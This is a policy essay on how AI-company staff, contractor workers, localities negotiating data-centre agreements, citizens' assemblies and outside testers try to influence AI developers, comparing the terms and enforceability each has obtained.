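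The clause benefits the testers. If ZeniMax bought a system that finds bugs automatically, the union could demand talks about retraining or severance pay before anyone lost a job. But the clause covers only AI's effects on employees at work. Microsoft has agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, and the contract gives the testers no say in that.

The neutrality agreement may be the more useful precedent for other unions. The CWA got it by offering something Microsoft badly wanted when regulators could block its $69 billion purchase. DeepMind's staff have had no similar opportunity, and Google has contested their campaign. According to Steinhorn, management at first told staff that unions were undemocratic.

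### Workers employed by contractors

Many of the people AI systems depend on, such as data labellers and content moderators, have much less leverage than a DeepMind researcher. Labellers mark up the examples that models learn from, and moderators remove violent or abusive material. Outsourcing companies often employ them, so the company that sets their targets and uses their work can say that it isn't their employer.

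In Nairobi, the outsourcing company Sama employed people to moderate Facebook posts for Meta and to label disturbing text for OpenAI. The moderator Daniel Motaung tried to organise his colleagues in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, a decision that put about 260 moderators out of work. That May, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT through contractors voted to form a union.

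The vote didn't oblige Meta or OpenAI to negotiate, since neither employed the moderators, who made more progress in court. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya over their treatment and dismissal, but the ruling gave them no say over future work.

Even if a union wins recognition from a contractor, its members can still lose their work. If the union negotiates a rise from $2 to $4 an hour, the contractor has to charge its client more, and the client can move the work to another contractor, perhaps in another country. The union would then hold an enforceable contract with a company that had no work to offer. An agreement that the client also signs, as clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord, would help to prevent this.

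### Can staff stand in for the public?

The best argument for relying on staff is that they have leverage and knowledge. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and employees told Steinhorn that the lab worries so much about losing people that it hasn't had layoffs in years. Staff also see what a system can do long before outsiders do, and can notice a broken promise without a lawsuit or a right of inspection.

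Their leverage has limits. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in Europe and North America, so Google could move some work away from a strike in London. Giving in to staff could also be expensive for Google. When Anthropic refused a similar Pentagon deal, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some DeepMind staff want to organise now because they expect companies to claim soon that AI can replace researchers too.

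The lack of a public mandate is a bigger problem. DeepMind's staff can vote on who represents them, but people in Gaza or Iran can't, and neither can Americans worried about surveillance. Staff in different places also don't all pick the same cause. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem more concerned about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts. The London campaign would also be bargaining against the wishes of members of the public who favour supplying their country's armed forces.

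Staff also have interests of their own. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes the wider Google UK campaign to the layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about appraisal, pay and discipline. These are ordinary reasons to join a union, but they would compete with ethical demands in any negotiation. If Google offered a 10% raise in return for dropping the ethics body, the members would decide whether to accept, and the people the body was meant to protect would have no vote. Staff who own shares could also lose money if an ethical demand succeeded. A researcher with $500,000 of Google stock would lose $10,000 if giving up a contract cut the share price by 2%.

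None of this makes the campaigners insincere. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had taken part in the union effort, resigned over what she saw as inadequate human oversight in the lab's military contracts. She also disclosed a clause in researchers' contracts that barred them from criticising DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, the company is now seeking to amend those contracts retroactively.

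Staff may be able to do most for the public by bargaining for the freedom to speak about their employer. Researchers want this freedom for their own sake, and the public benefits from what they disclose, so a union would have little reason to trade the freedom away. An individual contract can also make it enforceable. The public would still need someone else to act on the information.

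## What do communities obtain when they negotiate over data centres?

A town can sometimes stop a company from building a data centre for AI models. A data-centre developer usually needs the local government to zone the land, issue permits and supply water, and it often wants a tax break as well. Officials can withhold any of these or grant them in exchange for promises. A contract that records such an exchange is a community benefits agreement (CBA), although many localities call theirs something else.

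A local government has the most leverage before it approves a data centre. If a company expects to make $500 million from one site and $450 million from the next-best one, it should be willing to pay up to $50 million for approval at the first. Once the company has its permits and has started building, the local government has little left to withhold, and the company can easily refuse a request for another $10 million.

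Lancaster, Pennsylvania, had lost much of its leverage by the time it reached an agreement. According to the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), a zoning officer advised in February 2025 that the city's existing rules already allowed data centres on two sites. The project's owners then bought the land, and by August they had begun converting an old building there. The one useful thing the city could still offer in November was an exemption from the zoning rules it was preparing for data centres, which it granted on the condition that the owners submit plans for the second site within two years.

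### Who signs, and who can sue

A local government can sign an agreement with a data centre developer, and so can a coalition of residents' groups, unions or environmental organisations. *Powering Progress*, a guide from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, calls the first kind of agreement public and the second private. Private agreements are still rare for data centres.

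Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so who signs determines who can sue. A coalition that signs can go to court even if the mayor doesn't want to upset the company. If only the city signs, a resident who can't sleep because of the cooling fans has to persuade officials to act. The Lancaster agreement explicitly rules out enforcement by any third party, so a resident couldn't sue for breach of its noise limit, though they might have a separate claim for nuisance.

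The NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template*, a model contract from the US civil rights organisation, would also give rights only to the parties. But it would create an advisory board with a majority of local residents and workers. The board would control the community fund and could start a process leading to an audit, mediation or arbitration if it suspected a breach. The data-centre developer would have no vote. In Lancaster, a six-member committee decides how to spend half of the money, and two of its members represent the owners.

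Local governments have a stronger mandate than coalitions because residents elect them. A coalition may represent only the people who came to its meetings, and some of its members may be taking the company's money, as happened with the Atlantic Yards agreement in Brooklyn. But elected officials often bargain in secret. The World Resources Institute reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centres have signed non-disclosure agreements. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* reports that a community group in Lancaster complained that it received the agreement's text only two days before the council voted. Residents can vote out officials who make a bad deal, but the Lancaster agreement lasts 20 years.

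A coalition also has less to trade than a local government. It can offer to support a project or drop a lawsuit, but it can't refuse a permit. In some states, though, it may be the only body free to make demands. Texas, for example, prevents local governments from requiring community benefits agreements.

### Ten agreements compared

The fullest evidence on what localities get is *Before Breaking Ground*, a 2026 comparison of ten agreements by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group. The group's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* explains that Lancaster's was the only signed data centre agreement posted publicly under the name "community benefit agreement". So the researchers used blogs and news stories to identify places where officials had negotiated, then searched for the contracts and filed public records requests for those they couldn't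 get otherwise.

This method would miss any deal that no reporter had covered, so the ten aren't a random sample. They may not all be final either. The comparison calls them executed agreements but describes some of St. Louis's terms as possibly still under negotiation.

The table shows how many of the ten mention each subject, with one of the stronger terms and one of the weaker ones.

| Subject | Agreements | A stronger term | A weaker term |
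|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 8 | Frederick County, Maryland: more than $110 million for listed projects | Pima County, Arizona: projected sums, paid at the company's discretion |
| Water | 6 | Lancaster: at most 20,000 gallons a day at each site | Festus, Missouri: details left to future agreements |
| Noise | 5 | Frederick County: 55 decibels at the boundary, where zoning would allow 70 | Festus: the limit already in the city code |
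| Reporting | 9 | St. Louis: yearly reports on electricity, water, waste heat and noise | DeKalb, Illinois: the company can redact records before the city releases them |
| Remedies | 9 | Marysville, Ohio: up to three years' taxes if the site closes for over a year | Pima County: no court orders to perform |
| Transfer to a new owner | 9 | Frederick County: needs county approval, and binds later owners | Marysville: often needs no approval, and releases the old owner on notice |

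Most of the agreements focus on money. Noise and water are two of residents' most common concerns, yet only about half of the agreements cover them, and several of those that do are vague.

Some localities gave up the power to make new rules in exchange for these terms. Frederick County froze its zoning laws for the construction period, and any county action that reduces what the company can build automatically counts as a breach. In DeKalb, new ordinances don't apply to the project unless the company accepts them. A locality that signs such a clause can't later threaten regulation to get better terms.

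Some agreements in the comparison set financial penalties for creating too few jobs, which contradicts its summary's statement that none has binding requirements on jobs. El Paso, Texas, can reduce its tax payments to the company if the site doesn't reach 50 full-time jobs. In Warrenton, Missouri, the company must create 70 jobs across two phases, with average pay of at least $100,000, or make extra payments to replace some of the taxes it avoids. The St. Louis terms include fixed damages for hiring too few people. In all three places, the company can still hire fewer people if it accepts the financial penalty.

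St. Louis also protects itself against tax shortfalls. Starting in 2029, the data-centre developer must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 by which revenue falls short of the city's projection, according to the World Resources Institute. If the city expected $40 million in one year and collected $30 million, the company would owe $1.5 million. The city would still be $8.5 million short, but the clause gives the company a reason not to exaggerate its forecasts.

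### What Cedar Rapids gave up

A large community fund can look generous until one compares it with the tax break. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the company will pay $18 million into a fund over the life of the project. The city will refund 70% of its property taxes for 20 years. The Federation of American Scientists puts the refund, after various limits, at about $529 million out of a possible $1 billion in taxes. The fund is therefore worth

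$18 million ÷ $529 million ≈ 3.4%

of the refund. For every $100 the city gives back, the community fund gets about $3.40.

Cedar Rapids didn't necessarily make a bad deal. It would still keep up to $471 million in taxes, or $489 million including the fund. The city is ahead by that amount if the company would otherwise have built in another state, but if the company would have come anyway, the city gave up $511 million unnecessarily.

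If the city thought the company had a probability *p* of building without a refund, refusing the refund would bring in *p* × $1 billion on average, which is more than $489 million whenever *p* is above about 49%. The true threshold is probably lower, because this calculation leaves out the public works the city agreed to build and a separate refund of fees on the site's electricity.

The company has a much better idea of *p* than the city does, because it knows which other sites it has considered and what they would cost. Future property values are also hard to predict, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments grant tax breaks only if they can reopen the terms after five years.

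### Lancaster and Pima County

Lancaster gave no city tax breaks, and the owners promised $20 million. Half goes to a community foundation for economic development and half to the city's clean-energy fund. The money is secured by a letter of credit, a bank's commitment to pay when the city presents the right documents. If the owners miss a payment, the city can almost certainly collect it from the bank without first winning a lawsuit, even if the owners have no money left.

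But most of the money isn't due yet, and some may never be. The owners had to pay only $250,000 at the start. Their other obligations begin once they have a construction loan and final approvals with no appeals pending. The $20 million is split equally between two buildings, with half of each share due when the owner gets financing and half when the building begins operating. If nobody builds the second one, Lancaster gets $10 million.

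The water limit is one of the agreement's best terms because it is low and easy to check. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, the previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, at least five times the new limit for each site.

The noise limit is harder to judge. No site may be louder at nearby homes than the quietest hour measured before construction. Columbia Law School and the Federation of American Scientists both criticise the limit for lacking a decibel figure, though the measurements should produce one. More seriously, the city can demand a retest of each site only once every two years. If a cooling unit starts rattling a month after a test, neighbours could wait 23 months for the next one, unless the city pays for its own measurements. Columbia also points out that two sites could each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

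The promise of 100% clean electricity has a larger gap, because the owners can meet it by buying renewable energy credits, which certify that someone generated clean power somewhere in the United States. A ten-year supply contract also satisfies the clause for all 20 years of the agreement. An owner at the first campus could instead sign a contract for 80% clean power and pay a one-off $2.5 million, or about $125,000 a year.

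If the owners break a promise that isn't about money, the city can ask a court to order them to keep it. According to the city's summary, this could include shutting a site down. But Columbia warns that small communities may not have the money or staff to sue a large company. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), also from Pennsylvania, would address part of this problem by making the data-centre developer pay the township's legal costs if the township has to sue over a missed payment.

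The Pima County agreement is much weaker. It covers Project Blue, a group of data centres that Beale Infrastructure plans to build near Tucson. The county's supervisors approved it three to two, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Beale committed to cool the site with air instead of water and to match all its energy use with renewable power. The deal also includes $15 million in donations, with $5 million for education and training and the rest due in later phases.

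The agreement strictly limits what the county can do if Beale breaks it, although the newspaper describes it as binding. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the county can't ask a court to order Beale to carry out the agreement, and it can't claim consequential or punitive damages. If the two sides disagree about renewable energy, they must meet and then go to non-binding mediation. If Beale matched only 60% of its energy use with renewable power, a mediator could suggest that it buy more, but Beale could refuse. No court, arbitrator or regulator could order a remedy under the agreement, so the renewable-energy promise isn't enforceable.

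The promise of air cooling may be more durable than the promise of renewable energy, because an air-cooled data centre is expensive to convert to water cooling. Supervisor Rex Scott, who supported the deal, called the written commitments "a laudable and significant accomplishment". Andrés Cano, who voted against it, warned about governments approving data centres "without enforceable guardrails", which the renewable-energy promise did lack.

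### A court order in Saline Township

Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents, negotiated over a data centre site. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025) describes the 1.4-gigawatt project as planned by the cloud company Oracle and the AI developer OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026), Related Digital and Blackstone are building it for Oracle.

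The township board voted 4–1 in September 2025 not to rezone the farmland. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. Michigan doesn't let a local government completely exclude a legitimate land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the township had no industrial areas. The township's lawyers warned that the company might also seek damages. The township settled, and its attorney called the settlement "the lesser of two evils", Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

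Even from this weak position, the board got more than the company first offered. Related Digital proposed $2 million for preserving farmland, $2 million for community projects and $5 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The board asked for $4 million for farmland and $8 million for fire services, and the final settlement includes both increases, bringing the total from $9 million to $14 million. The company also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit and a ban on water-intensive cooling.

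The settlement is about as enforceable as a local agreement can be, because it is a consent judgment, meaning the court has made the terms its own order. If the site is too noisy, the township can ask the court to enforce that order.

The township did much worse on tax. The settlement required it to approve a tax exemption, so it couldn't withhold approval to get something new. Oracle asked for a 50% cut for 12 years on a project it valued at $43 billion. On 14 July 2026 the board approved a cut based on the settlement's value of $4.8 billion (Michigan Public, 2026, *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*). Three days later it accepted Oracle's figure instead (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*).

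*As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) puts the full tax break at $147 million a year. At that rate, Oracle saves $14 million, the full value of the settlement, in about five weeks. On the smaller valuation, the same 50% cut would have been worth roughly $16 million a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the board because other local bodies would have received some of the lost tax. In August 2026, opponents asked the State Tax Commission to reject the break (Meerschaert, 2026, *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center*).

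Residents have had trouble getting into court. Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, asked to join the case, arguing that the board had never voted in public to settle. A judge refused her request, Planet Detroit reported. She and other residents have filed a separate complaint against the township.

OpenAI gave Saline very little directly. Related Digital negotiated the settlement, which contains promises about land, water, noise and money. The ban on enlarging the site limits how much computing capacity OpenAI can install there, but OpenAI can still build elsewhere.

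### Voters who refuse

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. The measures that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine of the 40 were non-binding. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters opposed data-centre development.

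The places that voted were probably more hostile to data centres than average, since somebody had to care enough to put the question on the ballot. But developers can no longer assume that the next town will approve a data centre. In the earlier example, the company would pay up to $50 million for approval because it could make $450 million elsewhere. If other towns' refusals left it with a next-best site worth only $200 million, it should be willing to pay up to $300 million.

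A town that bans data centres completely has nothing to trade, although the ban may help neighbouring towns. Other measures still allow a deal. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. This could strengthen the city's negotiators, who can truthfully tell a company that residents will reject a poor offer. In Perry, Ohio, companies that want certain tax breaks must now provide financial guarantees.

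Voters can also overrule their negotiators before there is a contract. Residents of Ashville, Ohio, voted down a summary of terms that officials had adopted to guide their talks with the data-centre company EdgeConneX. Few people affected by AI have such a direct way to withdraw a negotiator's mandate.

It is too early to know whether these votes will improve the deals. The Frederick County agreement suggests that a public vote isn't always necessary. Some residents there wanted a referendum on the land the county had set aside for data centres, but Maryland's highest court blocked it. The county then obtained the largest payment in the Federation of American Scientists' comparison. Courts can also weaken a refusal, as happened to the Saline board.

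### Could a town bargain over AI itself?

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about the economic effects of AI as well as energy bills and land use. The agreements don't reflect the concern about AI's economic effects. The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of the ten agreements it examined under 15 headings, from lighting to foreclosure, and none concerns what an AI developer trains, tests or releases.

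The main reason is that the companies signing these agreements usually don't make those decisions. The first tenant in Lancaster is CoreWeave, which rents computing power to other companies. If the city wanted a rule about the models trained there, the site's owners would have to put it in CoreWeave's lease, and CoreWeave would have to put it in its customers' contracts. An AI developer that disliked the rule could train its model elsewhere.

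The NAACP template comes closer than most to addressing the effects of AI itself, because it would require the data-centre developer to assess and disclose job losses from automation and AI associated with the project. The disclosures might be useful, but a company that owns buildings may know very little about the jobs its tenants' software will replace.

A town would have a better chance if the AI developer itself signed. There is one precedent for a promise that goes beyond the site: in Frederick County, the data-centre developer agreed to publicly support a future state tax on data-centre equipment. A county might ask OpenAI to support a bill requiring independent tests of new models, in exchange for a permit the company badly needed. No agreement in the comparison includes anything like this. It could also be legally risky, since local governments mostly have power over land and buildings.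 Columbia Law School warns that a badly structured community benefits agreement can lead a company to claim that the government has taken its property.

Localities could also affect AI by refusing data centres in large numbers. The World Resources Institute cites a projection that US data-centre capacity could grow from about 60 gigawatts to 194 by 2035. The Saline site's 1.4 gigawatts would be about 1% of that growth, so blocking it would barely slow the industry. A hundred refusals on that scale would limit how much computing AI developers have, if the companies couldn't build abroad, but the developers would still decide how to use it.

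## Do citizens' assemblies and public forums bind AI companies?

A town can refuse a permit for a data centre, but a company doesn't need a permit to change how its chatbot behaves. Since 2023 several AI companies have asked samples of ordinary people what their models should do, but none is known to have promised to follow the answers. Some of the answers have affected products anyway, mostly where the company had little reason to object.

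Many of these projects borrow from the citizens' assembly. Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then select members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. Members read a balanced briefing, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. They then vote on joint recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

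A deliberative poll uses the same lottery, briefing and discussion, but participants answer a questionnaire before and after the event instead of writing recommendations. A control group answers both questionnaires without joining the discussion. If support for letting chatbots remember past conversations rose from 50% to 65% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, the event probably caused about 12 points of the rise.

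Polis is an online tool for mapping opinion. Users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other users, and the software groups people who vote alike and finds the statements that every group supports. It can handle thousands of people cheaply, but nobody has to read a briefing or answer an objection.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write an alternative list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

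Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution couldn't give the model a way to report anything.

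Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would score 0.57 and miss the cut-off of about 0.72, even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare.

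About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine categories tested and had about the same ability in maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

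Both models were experimental. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it stated in the model card that it had added a principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights. Outsiders can trace this change in a real product to the public's input, though it probably required little of Anthropic. The company picked the principle and could remove it without asking the people who had voted for it.

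### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. OpenAI set the broad question and each team designed its own process. One team asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should handle divisive requests, such as those for advice about abortion. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on them, which may be the programme's most concrete result. No particular change to ChatGPT seems traceable to any of the grants.

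OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then compared these preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants weren't asked to read the Spec. A version of GPT-5 used the Spec to rank the same responses, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

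The 80% figure may overstate how much the public agrees with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so the model could have matched participants' choices partly because of that training.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". They had some good reasons for caution, since participants had judged each prompt separately, without considering whether a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a large scale. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, who might have disagreed with how it had interpreted their rankings. The exercise did lead OpenAI to commit publicly to changing its written rules, which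 is more than most of these projects have achieved.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run deliberative events on its products since 2022, most of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Its first event on generative AI, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed what principles should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people. Meta's AI and governance teams chose the topics with Stanford.

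Democracy Technologies, an online publication, observed the event. Participants received a 50-page briefing and attended two sessions of about three hours, roughly a quarter of the time the Snohomish residents spent. An automated moderator ran the small groups and limited each contribution to 45 seconds. Some groups sat in silence because people didn't realise they could give up their unused time. Other groups had substantive debates, including one about whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what it would do with the results.

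Meta promised only consultation. Its *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) stated that the forum would "inform future product and policy considerations".

According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results guided features such as notifications about AI activity and helped a team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style. Meta also says an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, directly contributed to the addition of "mute assist", a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. These claims are fairly specific, but they rest on Meta's word. It is also unclear what Meta would have done without the forums. In 2023, for example, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as the users knew, advice that a company already wanting to build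 chatbot memory would have welcomed.

Findings that a company would rather not follow are a better test of whether a forum binds it. Meta's next AI forum, in October 2024, involved 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants preferred to let users choose what an AI agent remembers, instead of making memory the default or asking only once. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to select adverts and posts for them. It notified users in advance but gave them no way to opt out except to stop talking to the AI. Participants had asked for both notice and choice, and Meta's policy provided only the notice. This didn't directly contradict the forum's findings, because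 the forum had discussed personalised agents rather than adverts.

Meta has become somewhat more open about what it does with the forums' results. In April 2025 it promised to publish more about this, according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab also planned calls to tell participants from every past forum how Meta had responded. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, doesn't name any product change. It reports that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", which is also Meta's vision.

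### Six companies and 503 people

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for several companies at once. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as taking part. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked that the briefing was balanced.

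Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical or financial ones. They became more open to such tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

An industry-wide forum could make it harder for one company to design the exercise around its own product, but the questions still came from the industry. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that the companies would gather feedback on "complex questions the AI industry is considering".

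The companies' published responses have been vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists findings but no changes that Meta will make. The companies could easily have written a more useful response. PayPal, for example, could promise that its agents will never send a payment over $50 without the user's approval. That would follow directly from what participants said, and PayPal controls its own payments. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

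### A parliament that has to answer

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, remit and outcomes of deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. The remit matters because it can exclude some answers before deliberation begins. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that even governments limit what a deliberation can cover before they select participants. Nearly all the questions in these projects were about how a model should behave once it exists. None of the companies asked participants to decide whether it should train or release a more powerful model.

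Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped design Ireland's citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that an independent body should set the agenda. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has had something close to this since 2019, when its parliament created a permanent citizens' council by decree. The council's 24 members serve for 18 months and are drawn by lot from people who have served on an assembly. The council chooses topics, which the government, parliamentary groups or residents can suggest, and convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 residents to discuss each one.

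The parliament has to respond to the assembly's recommendations. For example, if an assembly recommends that every care home publish its staffing levels, a parliamentary committee must first discuss this with assembly members in public. The committee and the responsible minister then have to state whether and how they will carry it out, and give reasons if they won't. They explain their position at another public meeting, and a later session is held to check progress on whatever they accepted.

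Ostbelgien's parliament can reject every recommendation as long as it explains why, because only its elected members can pass laws. Residents who dislike the explanation can vote against those members at the next election. The parliament governs a region of about 80,000 people, so even a recommendation it accepted would have little effect on an AI developer.

But a duty to reply makes it harder to ignore inconvenient advice. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum considered 19 proposals. Ostbelgien's rules would have required Meta to answer all 19, including the ones about giving users an active choice over memory. Instead, Meta discusses a few findings of its choosing on its page about the forum.

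### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power they give the public. She classed the bottom two rungs as nonparticipation, the next three as tokenism, and only the top three as giving citizens real power.

| Rung | What the public gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | It runs the programme | None among these cases |
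| 7. Delegated power | It has the main say over a decision, or a veto | Grove City's required vote on large developments |
| 6. Partnership | It shares decisions through negotiation | The Bangladesh Accord; the Hollywood contracts |
| 5. Placation | It advises from within, but officials decide | Ostbelgien's assemblies, when they make recommendations |
| 4. Consultation | It gives its views, with no assurance of any effect | The Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and industry-wide projects |
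| 3. Informing | It receives information | A notice that a chatbot's rules have changed |
| 1–2. Manipulation and therapy | Organisers try to win it over or "cure" it | A panel that exists only to endorse a decision |

The company projects belong on the fourth rung, even though some of them used much better methods than the surveys and public hearings Arnstein had in mind. OpenAI's 2025 exercise produced amendments, but it stays on the fourth rung rather than the fifth because OpenAI's researchers and models wrote them, and participants only supplied the preferences behind them. Ostbelgien is harder to place. Its council has real power over which questions an assembly discusses, so on agenda-setting it belongs near the top of the ladder.

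The ladder measures power over a decision, which isn't the same as influence on AI. Anthropic's project is on a lower rung than the actors' contract with the studios, yet it added a principle to Claude's constitution, while the actors' contract has changed very little at AI developers. A developer's own weak process can sometimes affect its models more than a strong process at another company.

### Is good advice enough?

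Defenders of these forums don't usually claim that they bind anyone. They argue that a forum shows what people think after learning and arguing about a subject, while a poll records their first reactions to something they may know little about. A company can use those views to build something people will like better. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* adds that these processes could give a platform's policies a "people's mandate" and reduce the power of chief executives and partisan pressure, though it is disputed whether a random sample can give a mandate.

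Ireland is probably the best example of an influential citizens' assembly. In 2017 its assembly recommended that the country allow abortion, and the following year voters removed the constitutional ban. The assembly couldn't change the constitution itself, but its advice helped persuade politicians to hold the referendum that did. Those politicians had to face voters, whereas the public can't vote out OpenAI's management or call a referendum on its Model Spec.

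Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, told Democracy Technologies in 2023 that companies needed time to "build some muscle" in using the results. He also warned that the forums could become a permanent form of "democracy washing". Three years later there is evidence for both views. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their written principles, and Meta now publishes some account of what it does with the results. But no forum is publicly known to have made a company give up something it clearly wanted to keep, and the companies haven't accepted a duty like Ostbelgien's.

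Organisers might be able to get more from a company than participants can. Before the virtual-reality forum, Meta had to agree that the results could be published whatever they were. The Collective Intelligence Project insisted on keeping editorial control of its work with Anthropic. These were small acts of bargaining, possible because a company that wants a respected organiser's name on its forum loses that name if the organiser withdraws.

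An organiser could ask for a duty to reply on the same basis. A contract might require the company to publish a reasoned answer to every recommendation within 90 days, and let an arbitrator order it to do so if it missed the deadline. The company could still reject every recommendation, but it would have to give reasons that journalists, regulators and its own staff could check against what it did later. The main weakness is that the company could hire a less demanding organiser, so the clause would work better if the leading organisers all insisted on it.

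*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Landemore thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Its independence would let it ask whether companies should build a model at all, a question the companies' own forums have avoided. But developers wouldn't have commissioned its advice, and they could ignore it unless governments turned its conclusions into law.

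## What do agreements for outside testing give the public?

A citizens' assembly can recommend that a chatbot never help anyone build a weapon, but finding out whether a particular model would help takes specialists with access to it. Under a testing-access agreement, an AI developer lets an outside body examine its models, often before release. The developer can usually choose its testers, so what the public learns depends heavily on the terms the testers accept.

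### What makes access useful

Outside testers can find out how well a model's safeguards work if the developer gives them the version customers will use before its release. To learn how dangerous the model would be if those safeguards failed, they need a version without them. Testers who see only upcoming products miss the models a company keeps for its own researchers, which may be more capable.

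If the model arrives on 6 June, the testers have four days, and the developer has almost no time to fix what they find. Access to internal records and staff can matter as much as access to the model. Testers can use training data, incident logs and staff interviews to check a company's account of its own safety work, which they couldn't do by questioning the chatbot alone.

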